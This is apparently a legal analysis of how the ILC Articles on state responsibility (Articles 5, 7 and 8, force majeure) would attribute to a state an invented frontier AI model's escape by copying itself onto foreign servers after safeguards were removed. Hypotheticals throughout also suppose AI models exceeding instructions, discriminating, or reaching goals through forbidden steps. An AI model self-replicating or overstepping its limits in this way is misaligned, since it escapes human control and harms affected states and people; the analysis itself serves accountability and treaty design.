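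With a private lab, one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it, and a customer in another country may give it a task. This division is less common in an army, where the same state usually fields the weapon and employs the people using it. If the model had escaped while a customer was running it, the developer's own conduct might be limited to training and releasing it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability for AI agents remain also in national law, especially for the developers of the models.

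The customer could also be a government. If a third country's army were using the model for cyber defence when the model copied itself, Gaeta's argument would apply directly, and that country would be the responsible state. The claim might not involve the developer's home state at all.

### Whether unforeseen behaviour is an excuse

If the injured state proves both links, the home state will probably argue that nobody at the company wanted or expected the model to escape. This is not a defence in itself, because the ILC Articles contain no general requirement of fault. The commentary on Article 1 explains that whether there has been a wrongful act depends first on the requirements of the obligation in question. Intent, knowledge and carelessness matter only if that obligation makes them relevant.

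Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake prevents a breach, even for one of the oldest rules of war. An army may not make civilians the object of an attack, but Pacholska considers it defensible to say that a commander who does so through an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rule. In 2005, the commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for an intention to target civilians, and in 2017 the English High Court described the rule as a prohibition on intentional attacks. In the example of the military base, there might have been no breach if human sentries had wrongly confirmed the threat and the commander had taken every other feasible precaution. Gaeta takes the opposite view, that honest mistakes make no difference to many of the rules of war, including the ban on attacking civilians. The two agree that the attack is the state's act and disagree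 only about whether it is a breach.

The injured state may also have a claim outside the treaty, since the model entered computers on its territory. Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses this kind of claim in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, which the blog EJIL: Talk! published in 2026. Van Benthem assumes that respect for sovereignty is a separate customary obligation, though governments and scholars still dispute this. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with inherently governmental functions.

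Van Benthem imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself against outside threats. Without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem uses governments' published positions on international law in cyberspace to examine whether the obligation to respect sovereignty includes intent or some other mental element.

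The surprise of the people in charge is irrelevant if the obligation has no mental element, but if the obligation requires intent, the claim fails even when the model belongs to the state's own army. In van Benthem's example the state is the user, whereas in the invented case the injured state would also have to establish the link to the home state, because a private company's intrusion does not become a state's violation of sovereignty merely by crossing a border. Van Benthem observes that the AI break-ins of 2026 have so far involved companies, or companies and governments, and have not yet set one state against another.

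Some writers think that intent is becoming less important. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, sees the law moving towards objective standards based on an operation's effects, their cause and whether they were reasonably foreseeable. One reason is that nobody may be able to reconstruct why a machine-learning system acted as it did. If a state deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, Marques would treat harm from the tool's predictable behaviour as foreseeable. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* also finds that the legality of a cyber operation generally depends on its effects, and warns that automatic counterattacks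 could have unintended effects.

State responsibility does not generally require foreseeability, though it is a sensible test for a duty of care. A state can breach a flat prohibition through an event that nobody could have predicted, so much depends on the treaty's wording. A "no state" clause that bans the development of self-replicating systems does not mention intent, and a tribunal would probably not add that requirement. Foreseeability is central under an "ensure" clause, because a state can only direct reasonable efforts at risks that someone could anticipate. Drafters can avoid the argument by adding "knowingly" for a narrow ban or "whether or not anyone intended it" for a strict one.

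Finally, the home state might plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to comply. According to Pacholska, simple mechanical failures of a weapon usually qualify, but design failures do not. Gaeta doubts that states could easily meet the strict conditions after an unintended strike by an autonomous weapon.

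The force majeure plea looks even weaker for a model that escaped after a researcher had removed its safeguards. A state cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct helped to bring the situation about, or if it had assumed the risk. The home state needs an excuse for the copying only if the developer's conduct counts as its own, and in that case the removal of the safeguards counts as its own too.

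## Testing for delegated governmental authority (Article 5)

An injured state that proves people at the developer are behind the copying must still connect those people to the home state. Article 4 cannot do this for an ordinary private company, which is not an organ of the state, so the next article to consider is Article 5.

Viñuales and Hailes (2026), in *Article 5*, a chapter of a forthcoming Oxford commentary, reproduce the text. The article covers a person or entity that is not a state organ but that the state's law has empowered to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". The conduct of that body is the state's, "provided the person or entity is acting in that capacity in the particular instance". The injured state therefore has to show three things:

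- The company is not a state organ.
- The home state's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority.
- The company was acting in that capacity when it did what the injured state complains of.

An ordinary private lab easily meets the first condition because it is not an organ of the state. A nationalised lab is harder to classify because it may be one. According to the Commission's commentary, which the African human rights institute IHRDA reproduces in its case-law collection, neither state shareholdings nor a company's freedom from ministers' control decides whether Article 5 applies.

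Article 5 is attractive to an injured state because it does not require proof that any official controlled the company or knew what it was doing. The state that delegated the powers is responsible for how the company uses them, even if the company has full discretion.

The idea is older than modern privatisation. Before a codification conference at The Hague in 1930, Germany argued that a state is equally responsible whether it polices an area itself or entrusts the job to an autonomous body. It took the same view of private railway companies that the state allowed to keep a police force. By 1998 governments had privatised many public services, and Crawford told the Commission that governments did not want privatisation to narrow the rules of attribution. *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict* (Maddocks 2019) quotes his remarks and gives the fullest account of how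 Article 5 applies to security contractors and cyber companies.

### What counts as governmental authority

The Commission chose not to define governmental authority. It had in mind public functions that state organs normally exercise, and it accepted that what counts as governmental depends partly on a society's history and traditions. Its commentary gives four indicators: the content of the powers, how the state confers them, the purposes they serve, and how far the company is accountable to the government for using them.

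Maddocks thinks that only the content of the powers helps much in identifying governmental authority. A power to use force, or to control what private people do, strongly suggests it. How a state confers a power is weak evidence of the power's nature, since a government can hand over the same task by statute or by contract. Public purpose is too broad a test because it also covers schools and the post. Accountability to the government can even be misleading. Hannah Tonkin, a United Nations lawyer whom Maddocks quotes, argues that the case for attribution is strongest when a government authorises a military contractor to act and then fails to hold it to account.

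The Commission's examples are more useful than its indicators. In some countries private security firms guard prisons, where they detain people under a court's sentence and discipline them under prison rules. Airlines may have delegated powers over immigration control or quarantine. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys trains. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal's *Hyatt* case of 1985 involved an Iranian charitable foundation that could identify property for seizure, and the Commission thought Article 5 would have covered the foundation's handling of such property. Most AI companies lack the power that all these bodies have to act on people without their consent.

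Which functions count as governmental changes as governments outsource more. In 1971 Ago listed public transport and the post among the public tasks that private persons might perform for a state, but few lawyers would do so today. If "governmental" meant whatever a particular state does for itself, a government could reduce its responsibility by outsourcing. Two states could also bear different responsibility for the same function, which Ago called absurd.

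Maddocks therefore proposes a test that depends less on national habits. She asks whether a function is quintessentially governmental, like law enforcement or offensive combat, and whether it needs government authorisation because two private parties could not lawfully arrange it. Either may be conclusive. If neither is present, she considers the setting, including who benefits from the work, how closely it relates to military activity, and what tools or information the state supplies. She also considers whether the company has greater powers than ordinary citizens and whether it acts in the public interest.

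*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?*, an article on private military companies, defends a simpler standard, under which a state is responsible when it employs a company for functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. The exclusivity requirement would leave out many AI services, because banks and employers screen applicants with similar software. The standard would still cover visa decisions, since only a government can refuse someone a visa.

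### Whether a contract can empower a company

Article 5 applies only if the state's law empowers the company, but governments usually hire companies by contract. The Commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms contracted to guard prisons, which suggests that a contract can be enough. But the commentary also requires internal law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, and a contract is not itself a law.

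Crawford's solution was that when a ministry lawfully confers a public function by contract, the law that allowed it to sign the contract counts as the empowering law. That law varies by country. The British government can make contracts under its general executive powers, without a statute, while some other states need specific legislation. Maddocks accepts Crawford's solution and extends it to regulations, operating licences and concessions, provided that they actually delegate a public function.

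She also agrees with Crawford that the empowering document need not list every task. A contract for armed guards should specify whom or what they protect and whether they may use force, but it can leave out their patrol routes. A contract for an AI company to screen visa applications would probably have to specify which applications the company handles and whether it may refuse them, but it would not have to describe the model. This seems the better view, because if tribunals always required a statute, governments could avoid Article 5 by delegating authority through another kind of document.

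Article 5 is harder to apply when the delegation has no lawful basis. In 2011 the Syrian government armed civilians known as the Shabbiha and used them alongside its security forces to crush demonstrations, apparently without any authority in Syrian law. On the wording of Article 5, which requires that the state's law confer the authority, their conduct was not Syria's. Maddocks argues that any positive authorisation by the state should be enough, whether or not it was lawful. She notes that the ICJ did not mention domestic law when it referred to Article 5 in *Armed Activities* (2005) and *Bosnian Genocide*. Ago's 1971 draft did not require a basis in domestic law, and Japan later proposed deleting that requirement.

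Crawford kept the requirement because these bodies usually exercise authority that the law has delegated to them. He thought Article 8 would cover anyone who acted for the state without that delegation. Maddocks replies that Article 8 often fails for lack of evidence that the state controlled the group. Her version would stop a state from benefiting from its own illegality, but an injured state that relied on it would have to ask a tribunal to disregard part of the text.

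The dispute matters for AI because governments often cooperate with technology companies informally. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant, reportedly with help from American intelligence, publicly blamed China for a series of intrusions and data thefts. Maddocks thinks that the more a company depends on such help to perform a public function, the more likely it is that the state has empowered it. A government that only tolerates companies breaking into their attackers' computers has not empowered them, though it may have breached its own duty of due diligence.

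It is also uncertain whether a court order delegates governmental authority. Technology companies sometimes get a court's permission to take down botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. Courts are state organs, so their permission looks like empowerment by law. But American police need similar permission for their own operations, which suggests that the order removes a legal obstacle rather than delegating a power.

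Article 5 could matter after an escape. The developer in the invented case might ask a court in the home state for permission to delete the escaped copy. If the court agreed and the developer broke into servers in the injured state to delete it, the injured state could argue that the home state had empowered the break-in, even if the original copying was private.

### Acting in a public capacity

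A company with governmental powers does not use them in everything it does. Two investment tribunals rejected large claims partly for this reason.

The first case, *Jan de Nul v. Egypt*, concerned the dredging of the Suez Canal. Two Belgian companies won the contract in 1992 and finished the work about three years later. They claimed US$80 million, alleging that the Suez Canal Authority, the Egyptian agency responsible for the canal, had misrepresented the size of the job (Vis-Dunbar, 2008, *Belgium dredging companies fail in arbitration against Egypt*). The tribunal found that the Authority was not a state organ. Egyptian law had given it some governmental authority, including the power to issue decrees on navigation and collect charges, but it sought bids for the dredging as any customer would, to get a good price. The tribunal therefore did not attribute the alleged fraud to Egypt under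 Article 5, even though maintaining the canal was the Authority's main public task. In November 2008 it dismissed the whole claim, including a complaint about the Egyptian courts.

UNCTAD's *Hamester v. Ghana* describes a claim by a German company that had formed a joint venture with the Ghana Cocoa Board, a statutory body, to renovate a cocoa-processing factory in Takoradi. The company alleged that the Board had broken their agreement, in particular by failing to supply cocoa beans in 2002. It put its losses at more than €100 million, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The tribunal accepted that the Board had some governmental powers, but found that it had acted as a commercial partner in the dispute over prices and deliveries. In June 2010 the tribunal held that this conduct was not attributable to Ghana and rejected the claim.

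In both cases the tribunals looked for the use of a public power and did not accept a public purpose as enough. A company that trains a medical model for a national health service may serve a public purpose, but it acts privately unless it uses a power over patients or doctors that the law has given it.

This distinction does not apply to state organs. If a ministry cheats a supplier, the conduct is the state's under Article 4, even if the deal was purely commercial. A government agency that buys a model therefore acts for the state throughout the purchase, while a company empowered under Article 5 might not when buying the same model.

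### When the company or its model disobeys

When a company is exercising governmental authority, Article 7 attributes its conduct to the state "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". Governments rarely authorise contractors to break international law, so Article 5 would achieve little without this rule.

Maddocks applies this rule to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where interrogators from the contractor CACI allegedly beat and starved detainees in 2003. The US government had not authorised such treatment, and the contract may have prohibited it. Maddocks still attributes the abuse to the United States because it was incidental to the contractors' role as interrogators. An offence that a contractor commits off duty, out of uniform and away from work would usually be private.

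The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives an example closer to AI. A state empowers a company to defend government networks by passive means only, but the company "hacks back" against an attacker. The counterattack is the state's act because the company exceeded its authority while defending those networks. If a contractor's employees commit cybercrime unrelated to their work for the state, Article 7 does not apply.

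If a model exceeds its instructions, the lawyer should treat the company as having exceeded its authority, because the model is the company's tool. Suppose a statute lets a company decide visa applications and the ministry has told the company not to consider applicants' religion, but its model refuses people because of their religion. Those refusals are the state's acts because the company was deciding visas when it issued them, even if it had configured the model to ignore religion.

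The visa model might instead copy itself onto servers in another country. If it did so to get through a backlog of applications, the copying would resemble the hack-back, because both are unauthorised ways of doing the delegated job. If the company was using the model to test a new product for banks, the copying would be part of its private business, like the railway's ticket sales. The hardest case to classify is a copy made overnight for no reason anyone can reconstruct.

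A tribunal might then consider the means the model used to escape. In *Caire* (1929), a claims commission held Mexico responsible after two army officers shot a Frenchman who had refused to give them money. The officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. According to the commentary on IHRDA's site, the commission would have found Mexico not responsible only if the act had no connection with the officers' official function. If the visa model escaped by using the ministry's login to a foreign database, the injured state could make a similar argument.

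Repeated escapes would also strengthen the injured state's case. Under the commentary to Article 7, the distinction between official and private conduct may not matter if the conduct is so systematic or recurrent that the state should have known of it and taken steps to prevent it. A ministry that left the visa model running after several similar incidents could not easily argue that the next one was the company's private conduct.

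Article 7 cannot create a delegation of governmental authority where the state made none. In the invented case, the manager who approved the test may have broken the company's own rules, but the home state had not given the company any governmental authority to exceed.

### Applying the test to AI companies

Training a frontier model normally fails the test, because private companies can arrange it among themselves and it gives them no authority over anyone. A licence would not change this, because the Commission distinguishes laws that confer public authority from laws that permit an activity as part of general regulation. It describes Article 5 as "a narrow category". If a government called frontier AI a national priority, that would not be enough either, because an important public purpose did not suffice in *Jan de Nul*. The developer in the invented case was testing its own model on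 its own account, so Article 5 does not attribute the copying to the home state.

Selling a model to a government agency normally fails the Article 5 test as well. The seller is much like a manufacturer that sells trains to a railway with police powers. The agency's officials, not the seller, exercise governmental authority, and whatever they do with the model is the state's conduct under Article 4. An applicant whom an official wrongly refuses on a model's recommendation therefore does not need Article 5 to attribute the refusal to the state, even if the official approved the recommendation without reading it. Whether a government's contract or funding gives it control over the developer is a separate question under Article 8.

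A company that runs visa screening under a statute, rather than only supplying the software, may pass the test if its system can refuse an application or delay a traveller without an official making the decision. Refusing entry is close to the Commission's example of airlines with immigration powers. The same reasoning could apply to a company with legal authority to grant or stop welfare benefits, because it decides who receives public money. The case for attribution is stronger if applicants must appeal to a public authority, and if the company must account to a ministry for its decisions.

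Only the decisions a company makes under delegated governmental authority would be the state's acts. If the company also trained a chatbot for consumers, that would remain private conduct. The injured party would still need to prove a breach, perhaps of a human rights treaty that forbids discrimination. Of the AI practices that campaigners want prohibited, social scoring is probably the most likely to lead to a case under Article 5, because a government could pass a law delegating the scoring of its citizens to a private company.

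More than one company may be involved. Suppose the visa contractor rents its model from a lab in another country. The lab looks like a supplier if it only provides access to the model, but like a subcontractor if its own staff decide applications. Maddocks thinks a subcontractor's conduct is potentially attributable to the state when the state's contract allows subcontracting, and that the position is less clear otherwise. A state that knew of an unauthorised subcontractor and tolerated it would be in a weaker position than one that stopped the work as soon as it found out.

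Military work can also involve governmental authority. Maddocks considers offensive cyber operations against another state, and the defence of government networks, likely to qualify. A lab that runs a model in an army's cyber operation may therefore act for the state, provided the law empowers it to do that work. A lab that only trains the model for the army probably does not act for the state, since private companies have long made weapons without becoming part of the government.

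Private auditors of AI are the least settled example. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Requiring developers to obtain an audit does not by itself give the auditor public authority. Financial auditors, for example, are not part of the government just because the law requires companies to have their accounts audited.

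An auditor would have a much stronger connection to the state if a law let it enter a developer's premises, demand documents or decide whether the developer could release a model. Many states authorise private classification societies to inspect ships and issue official safety certificates on their behalf, and an AI auditor that issued certificates required for a model's release would be doing something similar. If Illinois delegated such powers, the United States would still be responsible for their use, because international law holds a state responsible for powers that its constituent units delegate.

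Attribution would cover the auditor's conduct but not the developer's. If an empowered auditor ignored evidence that a model could copy itself, its failure to act might count as the state's own. That could be decisive under an "ensure" clause, because the home state could no longer defend itself by saying that its civil servants had never seen the evidence.

### Whether Article 5 is too narrow

*Attribution in International Law* (2024), a chapter in a volume edited by the law professor Melissa Durkee, criticises the ILC's attribution rules as too narrow and increasingly outdated. States have outsourced public functions in immigration, prisons and education, and as they lose control over these functions, they may also lose responsibility for them. The chapter also considers the opposite trend, the concentration of power in state-owned companies, and examines whether the existing rules are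 flexible enough for both.

Durkee (2024), in *Introduction*, adds that legal decisions about which acts belong to a state or a firm are often path dependent, with early choices shaping later ones. Article 5 fits this description fairly well. Its central examples still involve police and guards, whereas an AI company might affect far more people by running a system that schools or hospitals depend on. Article 5 might not cover serious harm caused by that system, because teaching and medical care do not usually involve governmental authority.

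Widening Article 5 to cover every company that does public work under contract could make a state responsible for an AI supplier that its officials had neither empowered nor controlled. Governments buy software, electricity and office cleaning from thousands of companies. A supplier's mistakes could then expose the state to countermeasures. Governments might respond by supervising suppliers more closely, but they might also avoid useful contracts or refuse to join a red-lines treaty.

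Maddocks's proposal to drop the requirement of legal empowerment would not have this effect, because a company would still have to exercise governmental authority and the state would still have to authorise it in some positive way. Her change would cover a company that secretly ran cyberattacks for a government, but not one that supplied the government's email. It would not help the injured state in the invented case either, because the home state had not asked the developer to exercise any public power, lawfully or otherwise.

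## Testing for state instructions, direction or control (Article 8)

Under Article 8, a company with no public powers can still act for a state if officials tell it what to do. The conduct of a person or group of persons is an act of the state if they are in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out that conduct.

A company can be a "person" under Article 8. According to the Commission's commentary, in the United Nations volume, a state may authorise conduct by a corporation, and that conduct need not be governmental. But there must be a real link between whoever acted and the state's machinery. In the invented case, the injured state would have to find that link between officials of the home state and the developer's test.

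Instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so proving one is enough. The Commission did not define them separately, but they differ roughly as follows:

- **Instructions:** Officials tell someone to carry out a particular task. The commentary's examples include people whom a state recruits as auxiliaries, or sends to a neighbouring country as "volunteers", without making them part of its police or army.
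- **Direction:** Officials lead the operation as it proceeds, for example by telling a company's engineers which computer system to enter next.
- **Control:** Officials have enough power over the operation to determine how it goes, whether or not anyone can prove a particular order.

Most of the legal argument has been about how much control is enough. Under the commentary, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct complained of must have been an integral part of it. Instructions must also relate to the conduct that allegedly broke the law. If the home state directed only the developer's work on military networks, Article 8 would not make the state responsible for the developer's separate test of a consumer chatbot.

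For the same reason, acting for a state once does not turn a company into a state organ, as Milanovic explains in *State Responsibility for Acts of Non-State Actors*. He was answering two critics who thought the ICJ's *Bosnian Genocide* judgment made the state responsible only for giving the instructions. On his reading, which the judgment supports, the private person's conduct itself becomes the state's. This matters because the "no state" clause does not mention instructing someone else to develop or use the system.

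### Effective control in *Nicaragua*

The leading case arose from United States support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. The United States financed, trained and equipped them, helped them select targets, and told them where government troops were. Nicaragua accused the contras of torture, rape, kidnapping, and killing prisoners and civilians, and argued before the ICJ that all their conduct was attributable to the United States.

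In 1986 the Court rejected that argument. Even general control over a force that depended heavily on American help would not show that the United States had "directed or enforced" the abuses, because the contras could have committed them on their own. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses occurred. Ago, by then a judge of the Court, agreed and wrote that the contras acted for the United States only where its authorities had specifically charged some of them with a particular act or task.

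By contrast, the Court attributed the work of a group of Latin American operatives to the United States. The operatives' work included mining Nicaraguan ports and attacking oil installations, and American military and intelligence personnel paid, supervised and instructed them directly.

The United States was also responsible for its own part in the war. By arming and training the contras, it breached its duties not to intervene in Nicaragua and not to use force against it, whether or not the contras' own acts were attributable to the United States.

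### Overall control in *Tadić*

Thirteen years later, the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1999) found this test unpersuasive. In the case before them, some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, applied only in an international armed conflict. Since the fighting was between Bosnian forces, the conflict was international only if the Bosnian Serb units were acting for a foreign state, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The law of war had no test for this, so the judges took one from the law of state responsibility.

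Their test depends on who acted. If it was a private individual, or a group without military organisation, the state must have given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. For an organised armed group, overall control is enough, which means the state must have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, as well as financing, training, equipping or supporting it. The state need not choose the targets or order each operation.

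The judges reasoned that members of an armed group normally obey its commanders and follow its rules, so a state with overall control of the group should be responsible for what they do. Otherwise, a state could avoid responsibility by giving no specific orders.

They also relied on earlier cases. In *Stephens*, a claims commission attributed a killing by an irregular auxiliary of the Mexican army to Mexico, without asking whether anyone had ordered the killing. In *Yeager*, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home in February 1979, again without looking for specific instructions.

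### The ICJ's answer in *Bosnian Genocide*

The ICJ responded in 2007, in a case where Bosnia wanted it to attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia. The Bosnian Serb army had killed some eight thousand Bosnian Muslim men and boys there in July 1995. The Court first found that the killers were not Serbian organs, either in law or because of complete dependence on Serbia. It then applied Article 8 and again did not attribute the genocide to Serbia. According to Milanovic, the Court saw no evidence that Serbia knew of the genocide while it was happening.

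Bosnia had relied on *Tadić*, but the Court declined to follow it, partly because the ICTY tries individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility. The Court said that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a conflict is international, but that a state's involvement in a conflict is a different matter from its responsibility for one act during that conflict. The Court also reasoned that states are responsible only for their own conduct, and that overall control would stretch the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

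The injured party must show state instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. Because the International Court of Justice has held that Article 8 reflects customary law, a foreign ministry lawyer should prepare any claim to meet the effective control test, even if another court might accept a lower degree of control.

### Cassese's defence of overall control

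The best-known reply came from Antonio Cassese, one of the *Tadić* appeal judges. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007), he accepts a strict test for private individuals but argues that practice supports overall control for organised armed groups.

Cassese's main complaint is that the ICJ never proved its effective control rule, and he found "a tinge of oracularity" in this. The Court announced the rule in *Nicaragua* in 1986 without citing any state practice or earlier decisions. The Commission then relied on *Nicaragua* when it wrote Article 8, and in 2007 the Court cited Article 8 as evidence of custom.

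He adds examples from after *Tadić*. In 2000 a UN working group considered detentions at Khiam, a prison that a local militia ran in southern Lebanon. It concluded that the militia was acting on behalf of the Israeli army, because Israel financed and trained the militia and coordinated activities with it.

Cassese also thinks the effective control test is impractical. Terrorist groups work in small, secretive cells, so outsiders are unlikely to find a state's order for a particular attack. It is easier to prove that a state pays a group and helps plan its campaign.

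The practice Cassese cites is weaker than he suggests. In an earlier article, Milanovic objected that *Yeager* concerned guards who were performing government functions. The Commission's commentary supports this objection by treating the case as an example of Article 9, which covers people who stand in for absent officials. Milanovic also objected that *Loizidou v. Turkey*, a European human rights case about northern Cyprus, dealt with jurisdiction, not attribution. Cassese disagrees, but concedes that the judges referred to Turkey's control over the area and only inferred control over the local authorities.

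His example from East Timor has a similar weakness. In 1999 the UN Secretary-General reported that the Indonesian army had been sufficiently involved with violent militias to make Indonesia responsible, even under the ICJ's strict standards. The report therefore doesn't show that a looser test was necessary.

Cassese's criticism of the ICJ's sources is harder to answer, because the 2007 judgment relied mainly on the Court's own precedent and the Commission's text. But doubts about the evidence for effective control do not show that overall control is customary law.

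### Why overall control fits a company badly

An AI company may seem well suited to the overall control test. It has managers, internal rules and employees who usually do what they are told, and the ICTY relied on similar features of armed groups. Cassese describes the groups as "normally" military or paramilitary, which leaves some room to argue that the test covers other kinds of groups.

But the ICTY explicitly required, for groups without military organisation, specific instructions or later public approval. It gave the example of the students who stormed the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran because it lacked adequate proof that the Iranian authorities had told the students to carry it out. An ordinary AI company has no military organisation either, so an injured state that relied on *Tadić* would still need to prove specific instructions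 or approval.

There is also a good reason not to extend the overall control test. A rebel army exists mainly to fight, so if a state arms it and helps to plan its campaign, abuses during the fighting arise from the activity that the state is supporting. A frontier developer, by contrast, may train models for the public, sell services to banks and run a research programme with a ministry at the same time. Helping to plan the research gives the ministry no control over a chatbot supplied to a bank, but the state could become responsible for that chatbot if the test were applied to the company as a whole.

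The test would fit better if a state organised a company's engineers into a unit and planned its attacks alongside the army's. Even then, the injured state would probably prefer to prove that officials directed the particular attack, because that would satisfy the ICJ as well.

### Recent rulings on Russia's role in eastern Ukraine

In July 2014 a Russian-made missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Two international bodies ruled on the case in 2025 and used "control" in senses that are easy to confuse.

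The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) covers the missile attack and many other violations between 2014 and 2022. Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state owes the Convention's rights only to people within its jurisdiction, so the judges had to decide whether the victims were within Russia's. They found that Russia had effective control over the areas that separatists held, and that elsewhere it had exercised authority and control over the people affected by its planned military attacks.

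The Court dealt with attribution separately. Russian soldiers are state organs, so their conduct was attributable to Russia. The separatists depended completely on Russian military, political and economic support, and the Court called them "a mere instrument" of Russia. It therefore equated them with Russian state organs under Article 4 from 11 May 2014. As Khachatryan (2025) notes in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia was responsible for the missile whether a Russian officer or a separatist fired it.

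The European Court of Human Rights based its attribution finding on Article 4, so the judgment does not settle whether Article 8 requires effective or overall control. In its reasoning on jurisdiction, the court did find that the separatists had carried out operations under Russian instructions. A lawyer could cite that finding as an example of the evidence a court may accept, but not as a ruling on Article 8. Russia took no part in this stage of the case, so it did not contest the reasoning.

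A lawyer who quotes "effective control" from this judgment should be careful, because the phrase means control over territory when the issue is jurisdiction, but control over an operation under Article 8. The home state in the invented case has jurisdiction over the developer because it controls its own territory, but this does not show that it controlled the developer's test.

The other ruling came from the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Australia and the Netherlands claimed that Russia's own conduct in the downing breached the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, so their claim depended on attribution. In May 2025 the council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* describes this as the council's first decision on the merits of a dispute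 between states.

Russia appealed to the ICJ that September (The Moscow Times, *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling*, 2025). According to the American Society of International Law, Russia mainly argues that the convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the council had no jurisdiction, or power to decide the case. Russia disputes attribution only as a fallback, so the ICJ would not need to consider it if Russia won on jurisdiction.

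### When the company goes beyond its orders

Private actors do not always do what a state tells them. Article 7 does not cover people who act for a state only under Article 8, so the commentary to Article 8 deals with this problem separately. It treats instructions and control differently.

A state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that others will carry them out unlawfully. If they do, the tribunal has to decide whether the unlawful act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the company's conduct in the course of it is still attributable to the state, even if the company ignored particular instructions.

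The commentary uses the word "incidental" in two opposite ways. Conduct "incidental to the mission" is part of carrying out the mission, and the state may be responsible for it. Conduct that was "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and escaped the state's control is not attributable. The distinction depends on whether the act was a way of carrying out the mission or merely happened around the same time.

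The ICTY took a stricter view of states that hire private people for lawful tasks. In its example, the authorities ask a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective seriously mistreats the diplomat instead. The ICTY would hold the state responsible because it had requested the task. Under the Commission's later commentary, the state could argue that it had not assumed the risk of such mistreatment. A tribunal would probably start from the commentary, but it might still find the mistreatment incidental to the detective's job and attribute it to the state.

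Article 8 is better read as requiring the state to control the operation, not the violation itself. The ICTY and Cassese read *Nicaragua* strictly, as requiring the state to order the unlawful acts. But the commentary clearly allows for a violation committed under effective control by someone disobeying instructions, which would be impossible if effective control meant ordering the violation. In *Bosnian Genocide* the ICJ also referred to control over the action "during which the wrong was committed".

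The choice of reading is especially important for AI, because a developer's model may reach a goal set by officials through a forbidden step that no person chose. Under the strict reading, the state would almost never be responsible for that step, whereas under the better reading it can be, provided that it controlled the operation and the step was an integral part of that operation.

### How cyber lawyers treat private hackers

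Cyber lawyers already apply Article 8 to private hackers. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that Article 4 covers operations by a state's own cyber command, so Article 8 is necessary only when the state works through someone outside its structure. They take the ICJ's demanding effective control test as the standard. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also applies this test to hackers outside the state.

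If an intelligence service gives a criminal gang a list of hospital servers and tells it to disable them, the attack is the state's act. The gang's attacks normally remain private conduct if the service only pays it, supplies malware and lets it choose its own victims.

Patriotic hackers who act after a minister's angry speech are also unlikely to be acting on instructions. In *Short*, an American claimed that Iranian revolutionaries had wrongfully expelled him. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not hold Iran responsible, partly because Ayatollah Khomeini's anti-American statements were too general to count as a call to expel Americans.

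Cassese's worry about evidence applies strongly to hacking. Nayak and colleagues cite the 2017 NotPetya malware, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries, and for which no state was held accountable. The overall control test would not necessarily help, however, because many hacking groups are loose networks with no military organisation.

Nayak and colleagues, like Gaeta, argue that a machine's autonomy does not affect attribution. Their argument is convincing for instructions, because an order to attack a server is the same order whether a person or a model carries it out. It is less convincing for control, because it is harder to show that officials controlled an operation if no one can predict or stop what the model does.

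Their own draft treaty clause would make a state responsible for harm from an autonomous cyber weapon that it authorised. The state could avoid responsibility only by proving both that it had a high level of human control when it deployed the weapon and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. This exception is nearly the opposite of Article 8. Close control could help excuse the state when the weapon exceeded its limits, whereas under Article 8 close control is a reason to attribute such an act to the state.

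### Three versions of the invented case

*The home state ordered the copying.* Suppose one of its intelligence agencies told the developer to have its model copy itself onto servers in the injured state. Attribution is easiest in this version because the agency instructed the developer to carry out the very act that the injured state complains about. It does not matter whether any official supervised the engineers or understood the model.

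The injured state might still lose under the treaty, because the treaty forbids self-replication without human authorisation and in this version humans authorised the copying. To avoid that result, the drafters could require authorisation from the state whose servers receive the copy. Otherwise, the injured state would have to rely on another rule, such as respect for its sovereignty.

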